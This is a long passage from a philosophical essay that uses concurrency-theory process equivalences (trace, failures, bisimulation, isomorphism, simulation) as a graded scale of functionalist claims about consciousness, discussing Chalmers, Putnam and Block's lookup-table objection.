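# Process equivalences as a scale of functionalist commitments about consciousness

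## Processes, functionalism and principles of invariance

In the philosophy of mind, functionalism is the view that what makes something a pain, a belief or a visual experience is its role in the system that has it, whatever that system is made of. Applied to consciousness, it is usually the claim that two systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences. If that is true, a silicon copy of a brain that preserves the brain's functional organization has the same experiences as the brain.

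The claim is only as precise as the phrase "same functional organization", which philosophers have used in quite different ways. Some count two systems as the same when they respond alike to every stimulus. Others require the inner workings to match too, perhaps down to the single neuron. Computer scientists face the same problem with programs and machines, and have developed a family of exact definitions, graded by how much two processes must have in common to count as the same. The definitions come from concurrency theory, the study of systems that can do several things at once, but they apply much more widely. *Comparative concurrency semantics and refinement of actions* (van Glabbeek, 1996) takes a process to be the behaviour of any system, and its examples include an elementary particle, a network of falling dominoes and a chess player.

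### Labelled transition systems

The basic object of the theory is the labelled transition system, a set of states connected by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with the action the system performs in moving from one state to the next, and one state is marked as the start. A state can consist of anything. Whoever describes the system chooses what counts as an action, so making a cup of tea can be one action or a hundred.

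Take two drinks machines, P and Q.

| | Machine P | Machine Q |
|---|---|---|
| First move | p0 —coin→ p1 | q0 —coin→ q1, or q0 —coin→ q2 |
| Second move | p1 —tea→ p2, or p1 —coffee→ p3 | q1 —tea→ q3; q2 —coffee→ q4 |

P accepts a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. When Q accepts a coin, it moves either to q1, where it can only serve tea, or to q2, where it can only serve coffee. Unlike Q, P is deterministic, meaning that it has at most one next state for each state and action. A trace is a finite sequence of actions that a process can perform from its starting state. The two machines have the same four traces: the empty sequence, coin, coin–tea and coin–coffee. However, a customer who puts a coin in Q and wants tea will sometimes be unable to get it.

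Theories of mind usually talk about inputs and outputs instead of bare actions. The conversion is easy: let each action be a pair, an input together with the output it produces. *Action Codes* (2023) defines a Mealy machine, a standard kind of automaton, in just this way, and gives as an example a machine with inputs a and b that outputs 0 every time with one exception. It outputs 1 in response to b if the input before was a and the number of inputs so far is odd. Three states are enough to do this:

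| State | On input a | On input b |
|---|---|---|
| E: an even number of inputs so far | output 0, go to A | output 0, go to B |
| A: an odd number, the last one a | output 0, go to E | output 1, go to E |
| B: an odd number, the last one b | output 0, go to E | output 0, go to E |

Each of the six cells becomes one arrow. For instance, the cell in row A under input b becomes A —b/1→ E. The machine then has the trace a/0, b/1 but not a/0, b/0, so its traces record its outputs for each sequence of inputs.

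### Coarser and finer equivalences

An equivalence sorts systems into classes whose members count as the same. In the lecture slides *Concurrency Theory*, Mennicke (2025) treats an equivalence as the set of pairs that are equivalent under it, so equivalences can be compared by set inclusion. One equivalence is coarser than another if it contains every pair the other contains, and the other is then finer.

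P and Q, for example, are trace equivalent because they have the same traces, but they are not bisimilar. Two states are bisimilar when each can match every move of the other and the states reached are again bisimilar. After the coin, p1 can go on to tea or to coffee, while q1 and q2 have one continuation each, so neither can match p1. Bisimilar systems always have the same traces, because matching every move in a sequence also matches the trace, so bisimilarity is strictly finer than trace equivalence.

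Isomorphism is finer still. It requires a one-to-one pairing of the states of two systems that preserves the start state and every labelled arrow. Such a pairing shows how to match every move, so isomorphic systems are bisimilar, but the converse fails. P has two end states, p2 and p3, from which nothing further happens. Merging them gives a system P′ that is still bisimilar to P but not isomorphic to it, because P′ has three states and P has four.

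Van Glabbeek places nine more equivalences from the literature between trace equivalence and bisimilarity, all for systems with no internal moves hidden from the observer. A later version of the survey, *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*, covers fifteen in all. They cannot all be ranked from coarsest to finest. For example, simulation equivalence is neither coarser nor finer than failures equivalence. Simulation equivalence requires each system to be able to imitate the other, but the two imitations may pair the systems' states differently. Failures equivalence compares what systems may refuse to do.

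van Glabbeek denies that it is the business of the theory to find the "true" equivalence. Which one to use depends on where the system will run and what its user cares about. That is sensible advice for engineers, but a functionalist about consciousness cannot take it over as it stands. Whether a creature is in pain presumably does not depend on anybody's purposes in describing it, so a functionalist needs a reason for choosing one equivalence that goes beyond convenience.

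### Three views of mind

Behaviourism, the ancestor of functionalism, places the fewest requirements on a system's internal workings. Logical behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle held that statements about the mind mean the same as statements about dispositions to behave, so that having a toothache is, roughly, being disposed to moan and rub one's jaw. The psychologists John Watson and B. F. Skinner instead tried to explain human and animal behaviour by lawlike tendencies to respond to stimuli. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) recounts, critics objected that a mental state does not produce any particular behaviour on its own. Someone who expects rain will leave their umbrella at home if they like getting wet, and a good actor can moan without having a toothache.

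Machine functionalism, which Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s, answers this objection by taking a creature's other mental states into account. It says that a creature with a mind has a machine table, a finite list of rules of the form "in state S, on input I, go to state S′ and produce output O". The creature's mental states are the states in the table. Expecting rain might then be the state that leads to taking an umbrella if the creature also wants to stay dry. Such a table is a Mealy machine, and hence a labelled transition system with labels I/O. Putnam preferred tables that give probabilities for the next state, which a plain transition system leaves out. A machine is also in only one state of its table at a time, whereas a person can be hungry, bored and cold at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason most later functionalists stopped identifying mental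 states with states of the whole machine.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) proposes the principle of organizational invariance, which states that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. He defines functional organization in terms of a system's components: how many there are, how many possible states each has, and how each component's next state and the system's output depend on the components' earlier states and the input. The components can be neurons, chips or anything else. Chalmers means the principle as a law of nature, so it is still conceivable that a functional copy of a person would feel nothing. He supports the principle with thought experiments in which silicon chips replace a brain's neurons one by one.

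"Fine enough" means fine enough to determine the system's dispositions to behave. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons probably suffices for the brain, and that a coarser level might. But this sets only a minimum level of detail. Many descriptions of a brain determine its dispositions, some in far more detail than others, and two systems may share one of these descriptions but differ on a more detailed one. The principle is therefore inexact until someone specifies which description the systems must share.

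### Invariance principles

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Flying is not an organizational invariant, since an aeroplane can keep its causal pattern while on the ground. Digestion is not one either, since metal parts could keep the pattern without breaking down any food. Chalmers holds that consciousness is an organizational invariant. The definition extends to any other equivalence between systems, so that a property is invariant under an equivalence if it survives every change that yields an equivalent system.

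Let x and y range over systems, each taken in its current state, which serves as its start state. Let E(x) be the experience of x, with "none" as one of the possible values. Experience is invariant under an equivalence ≈ if

x ≈ y implies E(x) = E(y).

An invariance principle is the claim that experience is invariant under some stated equivalence. Experience is invariant in this sense exactly when there is a function F on equivalence classes such that E(x) = F([x]), where [x] is the class of x. If experience is invariant, we can define F([x]) as E(x), because every member of the class gives the same value. Conversely, if such an F exists, equivalent systems have the same class and so the same experience.

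Chalmers raises the worry that a sleeping twin may share a waking person's organization but certainly not their experiences. Comparing systems in their current states avoids this problem. It also shows how the two classic objections to functionalism differ. Absent qualia would be a case where x ≈ y, x has an experience and E(y) is "none". Ned Block's example is the population of China, organized to reproduce the organization of a brain. Chalmers replies that it is just as odd for a mass of neurons to be conscious, yet brains are conscious. Inverted qualia would be a case where x ≈ y but the two systems have different experiences, as when one sees blue where the other sees red. Either case would refute the principle for that equivalence.

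Invariance under a coarser equivalence is a stronger principle, because it requires more systems to share an experience. Suppose that ≈₁ is finer than ≈₂ and that experience is invariant under ≈₂. If x ≈₁ y, then x ≈₂ y, because every pair in the finer equivalence is also in the coarser one. So E(x) = E(y), and experience is invariant under ≈₁ as well.

The drinks machines illustrate how much stronger the principle becomes as the equivalence gets coarser. Suppose, for illustration, that P, P′ and Q could each either have a particular experience or have none, which gives eight possible assignments. Isomorphism puts each machine in its own class, so invariance under it permits all eight. Bisimilarity puts P and P′ together and leaves four. Trace equivalence puts all three machines in one class and leaves two, since either all of them have the experience or none does. There are two trivial extremes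 beyond these. If the equivalence holds only between a system and itself, the principle rules out nothing, and if it holds between all systems, every system has the same experience as every other.

A pair of isomorphic systems with different experiences would refute invariance under isomorphism, and therefore also invariance under bisimilarity and trace equivalence. So a behaviourist has to answer every objection to fine-grained functionalism, and an argument for fine-grained functionalism does not by itself support behaviourism.

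None of these principles determines which systems are conscious. All of them would hold in a world without experience, because equivalent systems would be alike in having none. To decide whether a new system is conscious, one needs a known case, such as a waking human being, and a demonstration that the new system falls in the same class. In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma (2026) acknowledge this limit in their own proposal. They argue that conscious properties should be invariant under isomorphism of a system's "canonical functional structure", which one gets by merging all states that would give the same outputs under every possible future sequence of inputs. They say this fixes what a functionalist theory should be about but leaves open which structures are conscious.

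### Which equivalence goes with which view

We can now use the definition to ask which equivalence each view of mind requires. The table lists preliminary answers, from the coarsest equivalence to the finest.

| Equivalence | Two systems are equivalent when | View of mind it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Trace equivalence | they can perform the same finite sequences of actions | behaviourism about what a system can do |
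| Failures equivalence | they have the same failure pairs, each a trace together with a set of actions that the process may refuse after it | behaviourism that also counts dispositions not to respond |
| Bisimilarity | each can match every move of the other, and the states reached are again so related | machine functionalism, with states individuated by their roles |
| Isomorphism | a one-to-one pairing of states preserves the start state and every labelled arrow | fine-grained functionalism |

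The definitions in the middle column are standard computer science, but pairing them with the right-hand column is a proposal that needs testing. It may fail for deterministic processes. Van Glabbeek notes that the whole spectrum collapses for these, so the first three rows do not give three distinct views for a machine that always does the same thing in the same circumstances. The last row also falls short of Chalmers's principle, which requires a richer automaton because a plain transition system does not show which parts a state has.

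It is also unsettled how far down the table a functionalist should go. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) judged their first proposal incomplete within weeks of making it. That proposal compares only the inputs and outputs of whole systems, so it puts a brain-like network in the same class as a giant lookup table with the same responses. Their revised version also compares what happens inside the systems after interventions on their internal mechanisms. In the terms used here, they moved to a finer equivalence and accepted a weaker principle.

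Agreement over a single run is too weak a kind of sameness to appear in the table. Putnam later argued that almost any physical object implements every finite automaton, because one can pair the states the object passes through between 12:00 and 12:10, for example, with the states the automaton would pass through. Chalmers answers that implementation also depends on what the system would do in states it never enters. For every rule in the machine table, if the system were in the first state, it would have to go on to the next. Kanai and Ma have the same requirement, and call reading a computation off one recorded trajectory "a cheap trick".

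The formal definition shows why a single shared run would be a bad basis for invariance. Suppose two systems match if there is some run that both can perform. This relation is not an equivalence, because it is not transitive. Suppose x can do only a, z can do only b, and y can do either. Then x matches y and y matches z, but x does not match z. If matching systems had the same experience, x would feel what y feels and y would feel what z feels, so x would feel what z feels. Since any two systems that can do anything at all have a possible go-between like y, all such systems would have to feel the same.

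People at the other end of the scale think that no row of the table is enough. If consciousness needs a particular biochemistry, two isomorphic systems can differ in experience because one consists of living cells and the other of silicon. Because the rows are ordered by strength, rejecting the last row means rejecting them all. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) raises this objection to Kanai's earlier proposal that consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic causal organization. The paper grants that this organization is a real feature of the system and needs no observer to interpret it, but replies that two systems can share it without sharing their physical constitution. Functionalists have always said this, correctly, and it counts against them only if there is a further reason to think that constitution matters to experience. A biological view can still have its own invariance principle,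 based on an equivalence that compares materials as well as transitions.

### Verbal scales of functionalism

Two works from 2026 arrange views of mind on scales much like this one, but in words. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes four positions, from the most liberal to the most conservative. Behaviourists care only about bodily dispositions. Input-output functionalists, including Pelczar, care about how the states of the brain's output surface depend on those of its input surface. Mainstream functionalists care about the processing in between, and organicists require a living organism. The case that separates the two middle views is "Blockhead", a body whose brain has been replaced by a computer that looks up every pattern of sensory signals in an enormous set of spreadsheets and sends back the listed response. Pelczar thinks this design doesn't prevent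 Blockhead from having a mind, while a mainstream functionalist thinks it does.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish five levels at which one can describe a system: its behaviour, its computations, its intrinsic causal structure, its functions as an organism and its coupling with an environment. They come closer to the formal picture because they treat a level as a way of grouping finer states into equivalence classes. The critical level for consciousness is the coarsest one that keeps every distinction relevant to experience. Behaviourists put it at the first level and biological naturalists much further down. In the paper's illustrative assessments of current language models, the credence that such a system has the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and spreads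 one's confidence over the levels.

The verbal scales lack a test for when two systems are the same at a given level. Chandaria and colleagues group together all implementations of one algorithm, and they give clear examples of different algorithms, such as bubble sort and merge sort. But "same algorithm" is too vague to decide whether P counts as the same as P′, which differs from it only in having one end state instead of two. The formal relations do decide this case, since P and P′ are bisimilar but not isomorphic. Pelczar's "global functional organization" is too vague in the same way. A formal scale also lets one prove that one commitment entails another, where a verbal scale can only make it look likely.

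Hanson and Walker (2020) proposed an earlier, partly formal scale in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*. It has three levels: the abstract table of states, the encoding of those states in components, and the logic gates. They designed two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Both circuits have three bits of memory and go through the same cycle of eight states, but only one contains feedback. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a measure of how far a system's parts constrain one another, assigns a positive value to the circuit with feedback and zero to the other. So the theory's measure is not invariant under isomorphism of the abstract tables. Hanson and Walker conclude that one must first choose the level at which one infers experience from evidence, and then require a theory's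 predictions to be invariant under any change below it. Their scale is exact about components, but it has only one level for the abstract table, so it does not separate trace equivalence, failures equivalence and bisimilarity, which differ at that level.

Verbal definitions still have the advantage that they can express degrees of similarity. Pelczar defines both middle positions with a second clause, that systems with similar properties of the relevant kind have correspondingly similar mental properties. An equivalence cannot express this, since two systems are either in the same class or not. A brain that loses one neuron is no longer isomorphic to what it was, and an invariance principle by itself leaves open whether its experience changes slightly, completely or not at all.

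## Trace and failures equivalence as forms of behaviourism

A behaviourist compares systems by what an outsider can observe of them. Process theory has several equivalences of this kind, which differ in what the outsider can see and do. Their definitions use I(q), the set of actions that a system in state q can perform next.

A completed trace is a trace that can lead to a state q where I(q) is empty, so that nothing more can happen. Computer scientists call this deadlock. A failure pair ⟨σ, X⟩ consists of a trace σ and a set of actions X, such that σ can lead to a state q where I(q) contains no member of X. If the environment offers only the actions in X when the process is in q, the process does nothing. Two processes are completed trace equivalent if they have the same traces and the same completed traces, and failures equivalent if they have the same failure pairs.

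The failure pairs of a process determine its traces and its completed traces. Every state refuses the empty set, so σ is a trace exactly when ⟨σ, ∅⟩ is a failure pair. Only a deadlocked state refuses the set Act of all actions, so σ is a completed trace exactly when ⟨σ, Act⟩ is a failure pair. Failures equivalence is therefore at least as fine as completed trace equivalence, which is at least as fine as trace equivalence. Two pairs of small processes show that both comparisons are strict.

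### Displays and switches

Van Glabbeek explains each equivalence with an imaginary machine. The process is in a closed box and can follow any path its transition system allows, while an observer watches from outside. On the machine for traces, the observer sees only a display with the name of the current action. If the process stops, the last name stays on the display, so the observer cannot tell a process that has stopped from one whose last action is taking a long time. On the machine for completed traces, the display goes blank when the process deadlocks.

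In the usual notation, ab is the process that performs a, then b, then stops, and + marks a choice. The table compares four processes.

| Process | Traces | Completed traces | Sets it may refuse after a |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | empty, a, ab | ab | any set without b |
| ab+a | empty, a, ab | a, ab | any set |
| a(b+c) | empty, a, ab, ac | ab, ac | any set with neither b nor c |
| ab+ac | empty, a, ab, ac | ab, ac | any set that lacks b or lacks c |

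An observer of the machine for traces could never tell whether the box contained ab or ab+a, however long they watched. Both processes sometimes show a and then b, and a display stuck on a could just mean that a is slow. If the display can go blank when the process stops, the observer can distinguish the two, because some runs of ab+a show a and then nothing, whereas ab never stops before b.

A blank display does not distinguish a(b+c) from ab+ac. These are the drinks machines P and Q again, with a for the coin, b for tea and c for coffee, and both go blank only after serving a drink. To tell them apart, the observer has to interfere, so the failures machine adds a switch for each action that lets the observer block it or leave it free. The process can start only free actions. If every action it could perform next is blocked, the display goes blank, and the observer writes down the trace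 so far and the set of free actions, all of which the process has refused.

Suppose the observer allows the coin and then leaves only tea free. P always serves tea, but the coin takes Q to a state that leads to only one drink. If that drink is coffee, the display goes blank and the observer records the failure pair ⟨coin, {tea}⟩, which P does not have. If coin, tea and coffee are the only actions, P has 22 failure pairs and Q has 26. The four extra pairs all come after the coin, when Q may refuse tea alone, coffee alone, or either of these together with a second coin.

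A customer who will only take tea can take the place of the switches. Suppose this customer is the process ab, and an action happens only when both machine and customer can perform it. Then P together with the customer behaves as ab, while Q together with the customer behaves as ab+a, because the machine will sometimes serve only coffee. These combinations are the other pair of processes, so a display that goes blank is now enough to distinguish them.

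This works in general. Van Glabbeek, in *The Linear Time*, the later version of the survey, proves that failures equivalence is the coarsest equivalence that respects deadlock and still holds when equivalent processes are run with the same partner. Suppose ⟨σ, X⟩ is a failure pair of g but not of h. Choose a partner that performs σ and then offers a choice between the actions in X. With this partner, g can get stuck after σ, but h cannot. Bergstra, Klop and Olderog (1988), in *Readies and Failures in the Algebra of Communicating Processes*, similarly characterise failures equivalence as the maximal congruence consistent with trace semantics. An equivalence is a congruence if replacing part of a system with an equivalent part always gives an equivalent system. So anyone who expects systems to interact and cares whether they get stuck has to take refusals into account.

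Other machines give the observer a little more information. The readiness machine has a lamp for each action, and when the process is idle, the lamps show every action it is ready to do. The observer then records a ready pair, which is a trace together with the exact set I(q). Compare ab+ac with ab+a(b+c)+ac, a drinks machine that sometimes keeps both drinks available after the coin. They have the same failure pairs, because the tea-only state refuses everything that the state offering both drinks refuses. But only ab+a(b+c)+ac has the ready pair ⟨a, {b, c}⟩. The failure trace machine has no lamps, but it lets a stuck process continue once the observer frees an action it can perform, so a record can contain several refusals with actions in between. It does not separate these two processes, but it does separate a(b+cd)+a(f+ce) from a(b+ce)+a(f+cd), which have the same ready pairs. Only the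 first can perform a, refuse b, and then perform c and e. Readiness and failure trace equivalence are thus both finer than failures equivalence, and neither is finer than the other. Adding the lamps to the failure trace machine gives ready trace equivalence, which is finer than both. For equivalences based on simulation, the observer must be able to copy the process in the middle of a run.

### Traces as dispositions

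Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* treats a disposition, to a first approximation, as a set of conditionals, perhaps infinitely many, of the form "if the system gets input i₁, it emits output o₁". Traces whose labels pair inputs with outputs contain this information for whole sequences of inputs, including sequences that never occur. For example, a person who has never been asked about the price of fish still has traces in which somebody asks. So trace equivalence, unlike a comparison of actual behaviour, is a reasonable formal version of dispositional behaviourism.

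Because trace equivalence compares all possible runs, the behaviourist can also answer some familiar counterexamples. An actor who fakes toothache usually behaves differently from a sufferer in some circumstances, such as when a dentist offers to pull the tooth. If any sequence of inputs would produce a difference, actor and sufferer are not trace equivalent, and the invariance principle does not apply to them. The remaining cases are extreme, such as Putnam's "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but, as a matter of law, have none of the dispositions to show it. If such beings are possible, and could have exactly the traces of someone who feels nothing, then experience is not invariant under trace equivalence.

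Trace equivalence does not fully match behaviourism, however, because a disposition concerns what a system *would* do, and a trace only what it *can* do. Q can serve tea after a coin, but we would not say that it is disposed to serve tea to anyone who pays and asks for it. In process theory, this is the difference between may testing and must testing. After a, the process ab must perform b, whereas ab+a may perform b or stop. Van Glabbeek shows that if a must test specifies which completed runs are acceptable, the results of all such tests on finite processes depend only on the completed traces. So the traces of a nondeterministic system leave out part of what behaviourists meant by a disposition. Trace equivalence fits a behaviourism about possible behaviour, but someone concerned with what a system would do already has a reason to look at where it may stop.

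A behaviourist can accept refusals as well as traces. The two drinks machines serve the same drinks and differ only in when they rule one out. P does so when the customer chooses, and Q does so when the coin drops. Failures equivalence distinguishes the machines by this timing. Although the timing looks like a fact about the inside of the machine, a behaviourist can describe it without mentioning an inner state, by saying that Q sometimes takes a coin and then will not give tea. Ryle, in a passage that Block quotes, says that to judge a performance intelligent is to inquire into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents". A liability to withhold tea belongs on that list as much as an ability to serve it. The computer scientists De Frutos Escrig and Gregorio Rodríguez also group failures with traces. In *Process Equivalences as Global Bisimulations*, they class both as extensional,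 because observations of behaviour define them, and bisimulation as intensional, because its definition uses the transitions themselves.

The real difficulties with refusals are practical. People have no display that goes blank when they have finished responding. After any finite wait, a person who will not answer looks the same as one who is still thinking, whereas an observer can see a whole trace as soon as it has occurred. The behaviourist therefore has to idealise by assuming either an observer who can wait forever or an outward sign that the person has stopped.

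Whether refusals distinguish two systems can also depend on the size of the offer. In *A Theory of Communicating Sequential Processes*, the paper that introduced failures, Brookes, Hoare and Roscoe allow only finite sets X because, they argue, a realistic environment can perform only finitely many events at any time. Suppose that a fussy creature, after a greeting, will accept exactly one of infinitely many gifts. A second creature is just like it, except that it may also stop responding permanently after the greeting. The fussy creature can refuse any finite collection of gifts, since it may happen to want one outside the collection. No finite offer therefore separates the two, although an offer of all the gifts at once would. A behaviourist who counts refusals as behaviour must decide whether this difference counts too.

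It is also hard to stop at failures equivalence. A customer who waits a minute for tea, gives up and then takes coffee has observed a refusal and carried on, which the failures machine does not allow. *Failure Trace Semantics for a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (van Glabbeek, 2020) models this formally by adding a time-out to a standard language for processes. Trace equivalence and failures equivalence then both stop being congruences, and restoring congruence leads to failure trace equivalence. It is difficult to see what principle would let a behaviourist admit customers who wait but exclude customers who change their minds. So a behaviourist can accept refusals, and probably should, but then "same behaviour" stands for a range of equivalences that depend on what a system interacts with.

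### Hoare and Milner on how much to identify

The founders of the field disagreed about how coarse an equivalence should be. Tony Hoare's CSP (communicating sequential processes), a language for describing interacting systems, used first trace equivalence and then failures equivalence. An early version, *A Model for Communicating Sequential Processes*, represents a process by the traces of its possible interactions with its environment. Brookes and colleagues later developed the failures model to account fully for nondeterminism. Bisimilarity became the standard equivalence for Robin Milner's language CCS (the Calculus of Communicating Systems).

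*Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Strong Process Semantics* (de Frutos Escrig, Gregorio Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) quotes Hoare on the difference between CSP and CCS. In CSP, Hoare wrote, "we have made as many identifications as possible", keeping only the most essential distinctions. By his account, CCS had the opposite goal because Milner meant it as a framework for a family of models. Each model may identify more processes than CCS does, but none can identify fewer, so CCS identifies only the processes it seems absolutely essential to identify. Milner was still interested in observation. *Robin Milner's Work on Concurrency* (2022) recounts that CCS set out to study processes through their observational behaviour, and that notions of observational equivalence followed from this.

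A coarse equivalence has the practical advantage of making more equations true, so an engineer may be able to prove that a program meets its specification where the corresponding claim under a finer equivalence is false. The advantage of a finer equivalence is that a proof is more likely to still hold if the system later moves into an environment that can observe more. As van Glabbeek points out, a coarse result may fail in the new environment, and somebody then has to do the verification again.

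Hoare's policy gives a strong invariance principle when applied to experience, and Milner's gives a cautious one. But Hoare's reason for identifying programs is much weaker for conscious systems. If no user can ever notice a difference between two programs, ignoring it does the users no harm, and only their interests count. With a conscious system, the system's own interests count too. Even if no outsider can tell two systems apart, this does not show that they feel the same. A behaviourist needs a further argument that they do, and the best-known objection to behaviourism is meant to show that no such argument can succeed.

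### Block's lookup table

The objection relies on a machine that Block describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. It is an early relative of Pelczar's Blockhead, confined to typed conversation. The number of sequences of sentences that a typist could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because both the words and the time are limited. Some of the sequences read as conversations in which at least one party makes sense throughout. A large and clever team of programmers could in principle list all of these. To keep the answers consistent, they might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

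The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this for an hour and always makes sense. Yet according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. Block concludes that two systems can be alike in all their actual and possible behaviour although only one is intelligent. In the terms used here, intelligence is not invariant under trace equivalence. Thinking otherwise is an example of what functionalists call "liberalism", the ascription of mental properties to things that lack them. Block reports in *Troubles with Functionalism* that they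 accuse behaviourism of it.

The example also works without typing. A creature whose eyes worked like film cameras, sending its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots, could certainly be intelligent. Such pictures can form only finitely many sequences of a given length, so programmers could in principle list a response to each sequence. A robot with a large enough table of these responses could then do everything a person can do in any situation.

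Moving to failures equivalence does not rule out Block's machine. It would rule out a machine that picked a whole conversation at the start and could accept only the questions written in it. That machine would have the same traces as Block's, but it would stop responding at the first unscripted question, just as Q does when the customer wants the other drink. Block's machine searches its list again after every sentence, so it never commits to one conversation too early.

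Every process has a lookup table of this sort. Van Glabbeek shows how to build a process from a set of traces alone. Its states are the traces, and an arrow labelled a leads from each trace σ to σa whenever σa is also in the set. The result is a branching tree with exactly those traces. Block describes a variant of the machine that searches a tree of this kind. A similar construction works for failures, where each state is an entry recording what has happened so far and what the system will now refuse. So for any conscious system there is a failures-equivalent system made up of such entries, at least as a mathematical object. If experience is invariant under failures equivalence, anything that realises this second system has the same experience as the first.

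Block's argument is about intelligence, and only part of it carries over to experience. The machine can borrow its wit from its programmers, since one of them thought of any pun it types, but it can't borrow a headache in this way. Block's verdict ultimately rests, however, on how the machine processes information. He adds in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing is of the most elementary sort. This applies to experience if experience depends on processing, which a behaviourist will deny. For consciousness, then, the lookup table is more a test of what one is prepared to believe than a refutation of behaviourism. Most people find it very hard to believe that searching a list could give a machine the experience of being Aunt Bertha.

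### What a behaviourist can reply

One reply is that trace equivalence compares runs of every finite length, while a table built for one hour has no entries for the second. Block answers that human conversation is limited too. Few people could keep up a conversation for ninety years and none for five hundred, and the programmers could make the table long enough to match a human life. If the behaviourist objects that people could go on indefinitely but for death, boredom and full memories, then stating this idealisation means distinguishing memory from motivation and from the mechanisms of language, which are the inner components that behaviourism was supposed to do without. Block's answer seems right as far as it goes, and the formal definition doesn't help the behaviourist further, because a transition system may have infinitely many states.

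*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its processes. If so, the machine is no counterexample, because it and a person do not really behave alike. But this reply cannot save an invariance principle stated in terms of traces, because van Glabbeek's construction yields a tree with the same set of traces as any given person. The behavioural difference between the machine and the person would have to be something that no trace at the chosen interface records.

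Block discusses Daniel Dennett's suggested amendment, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. This rules out the table, but as Block points out, it also gives up behaviourism, because it places a condition on the inner process. An invariance principle that included the amendment would require systems to match in the efficiency of their methods as well as in their traces, so its equivalence would be finer than trace equivalence. Block adds that efficiency may not be enough. A computer that simulated every particle in someone's body would solve the same equations over and over, with no explosion, and in Block's view it arguably would not be thinking. That example is much less persuasive than the table, and Block admits that the argument for it is incomplete.

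The strongest reply starts from the size of the table. Block puts the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences at 10¹⁵, a figure he chose quite arbitrarily, and allows a hundred sentences in an hour. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block's main answer is that the machine need only be logically possible, because behaviourists were analysing the concept of intelligence. This is fair to the behaviourists of the time, and Block and Fodor also remark that behaviourism is generally held as a semantic thesis. But an invariance principle for experience need not analyse a concept. Chalmers offers organizational invariance as a law of nature, and a behaviourist can do the same for invariance under trace equivalence. A law of nature has to hold only for systems that could exist in nature, so a machine that could never exist does not refute it.

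Block has two answers to this. The first is that the table might be physically possible, for example in a region where matter is infinitely divisible and a head-sized volume could store any amount of text. No one has found such a region, and a behaviourist can reasonably wait until someone does. The second answer is better. Suppose it is a law of nature that everything that responds sensibly is intelligent. Either this law is ultimate, which Block thinks obviously wrong, or some underlying mechanism explains it, in which case intelligence should be identified with the mechanism. The same reasoning applies to experience. If trace-equivalent systems always feel the same only because giant tables are physically impossible, then their experience depends on the kind of processing that fits into a head, and behaviour is merely a reliable sign of that processing. The behaviourist's principle could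 still be true, but a deeper principle about processing would explain why.

Even that may be granting too much. Block also imagines Martians who behave indistinguishably from us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but have quite different psychological mechanisms. One mind might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another first translates them into a logical notation. These are ordinary engineering options, and neither needs an impossible number of particles. Block says, surely correctly, that it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. But invariance under trace equivalence requires that a Martian with the same traces as a human feel exactly what the human feels, which is a stronger claim than that the Martian is intelligent or has some experience. The size of lookup tables gives no reason to believe the stronger claim.

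## Simulation and bisimulation as accounts of functional role

Block's Martians behave just as we do but have different inner workings. A functionalist who wants to know whether their minds are like ours has to compare inner states by what they do. Simulation and bisimilarity are exact ways of doing this, in which we pair the states of two systems and check whether paired states can make the same moves.

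The examples are five processes from van Glabbeek, pictured here as speakers. Each hears a question (a), says "well" (b), and then says yes (c), says no (d) or falls silent.

| Speaker | Process | State after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | abc+abd | has settled on yes, or has settled on no |
| Ben | a(bc+bd) | open: may still say yes or no |
| Cara | abc+a(bc+bd) | has settled on yes, or is open like Ben |
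| Dan | abc+a(bc+b) | has settled on yes, or may still say yes or fall silent |
| Eve | a(bc+b) | may still say yes or fall silent |

Ann and Ben have the same ready traces, so even a machine with a lamp for every available action does not distinguish them. After the question, only the lamp for "well" is lit. After "well", only the lamp for "yes" or only the lamp for "no" is lit. But Ann, unlike Ben, has made up her mind before saying "well". Having made up one's mind looks like a mental state if anything does, so a functionalist has reason to want an equivalence that separates them.

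### Simulation, ready simulation and nested simulation

A simulation is a relation R between states such that whenever s R t and there is a move s —a→ s′, there is also a move t —a→ t′ with s′ R t′. If s R t for some simulation R, then t can simulate s. Two systems are simulation equivalent if each one's start state can simulate the other's.

Ben can simulate Ann, because if we pair both of her settled states with his open one, he can follow her to either answer. Ann cannot simulate Ben, because his open state can lead to either yes or no, while each of her settled states leads to only one answer. So they are not simulation equivalent.

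Simulation equivalence ignores stopping. The processes ab+a and ab are simulation equivalent, although only the first can stop after a. When it does, ab can match it by doing a, because simulation doesn't require ab to stop too. A ready simulation also requires paired states s and t to have the same possible next actions, I(s) = I(t), so it distinguishes these processes. Ready simulation equivalence, which requires a ready simulation in each direction, is finer than both simulation equivalence and ready trace equivalence.

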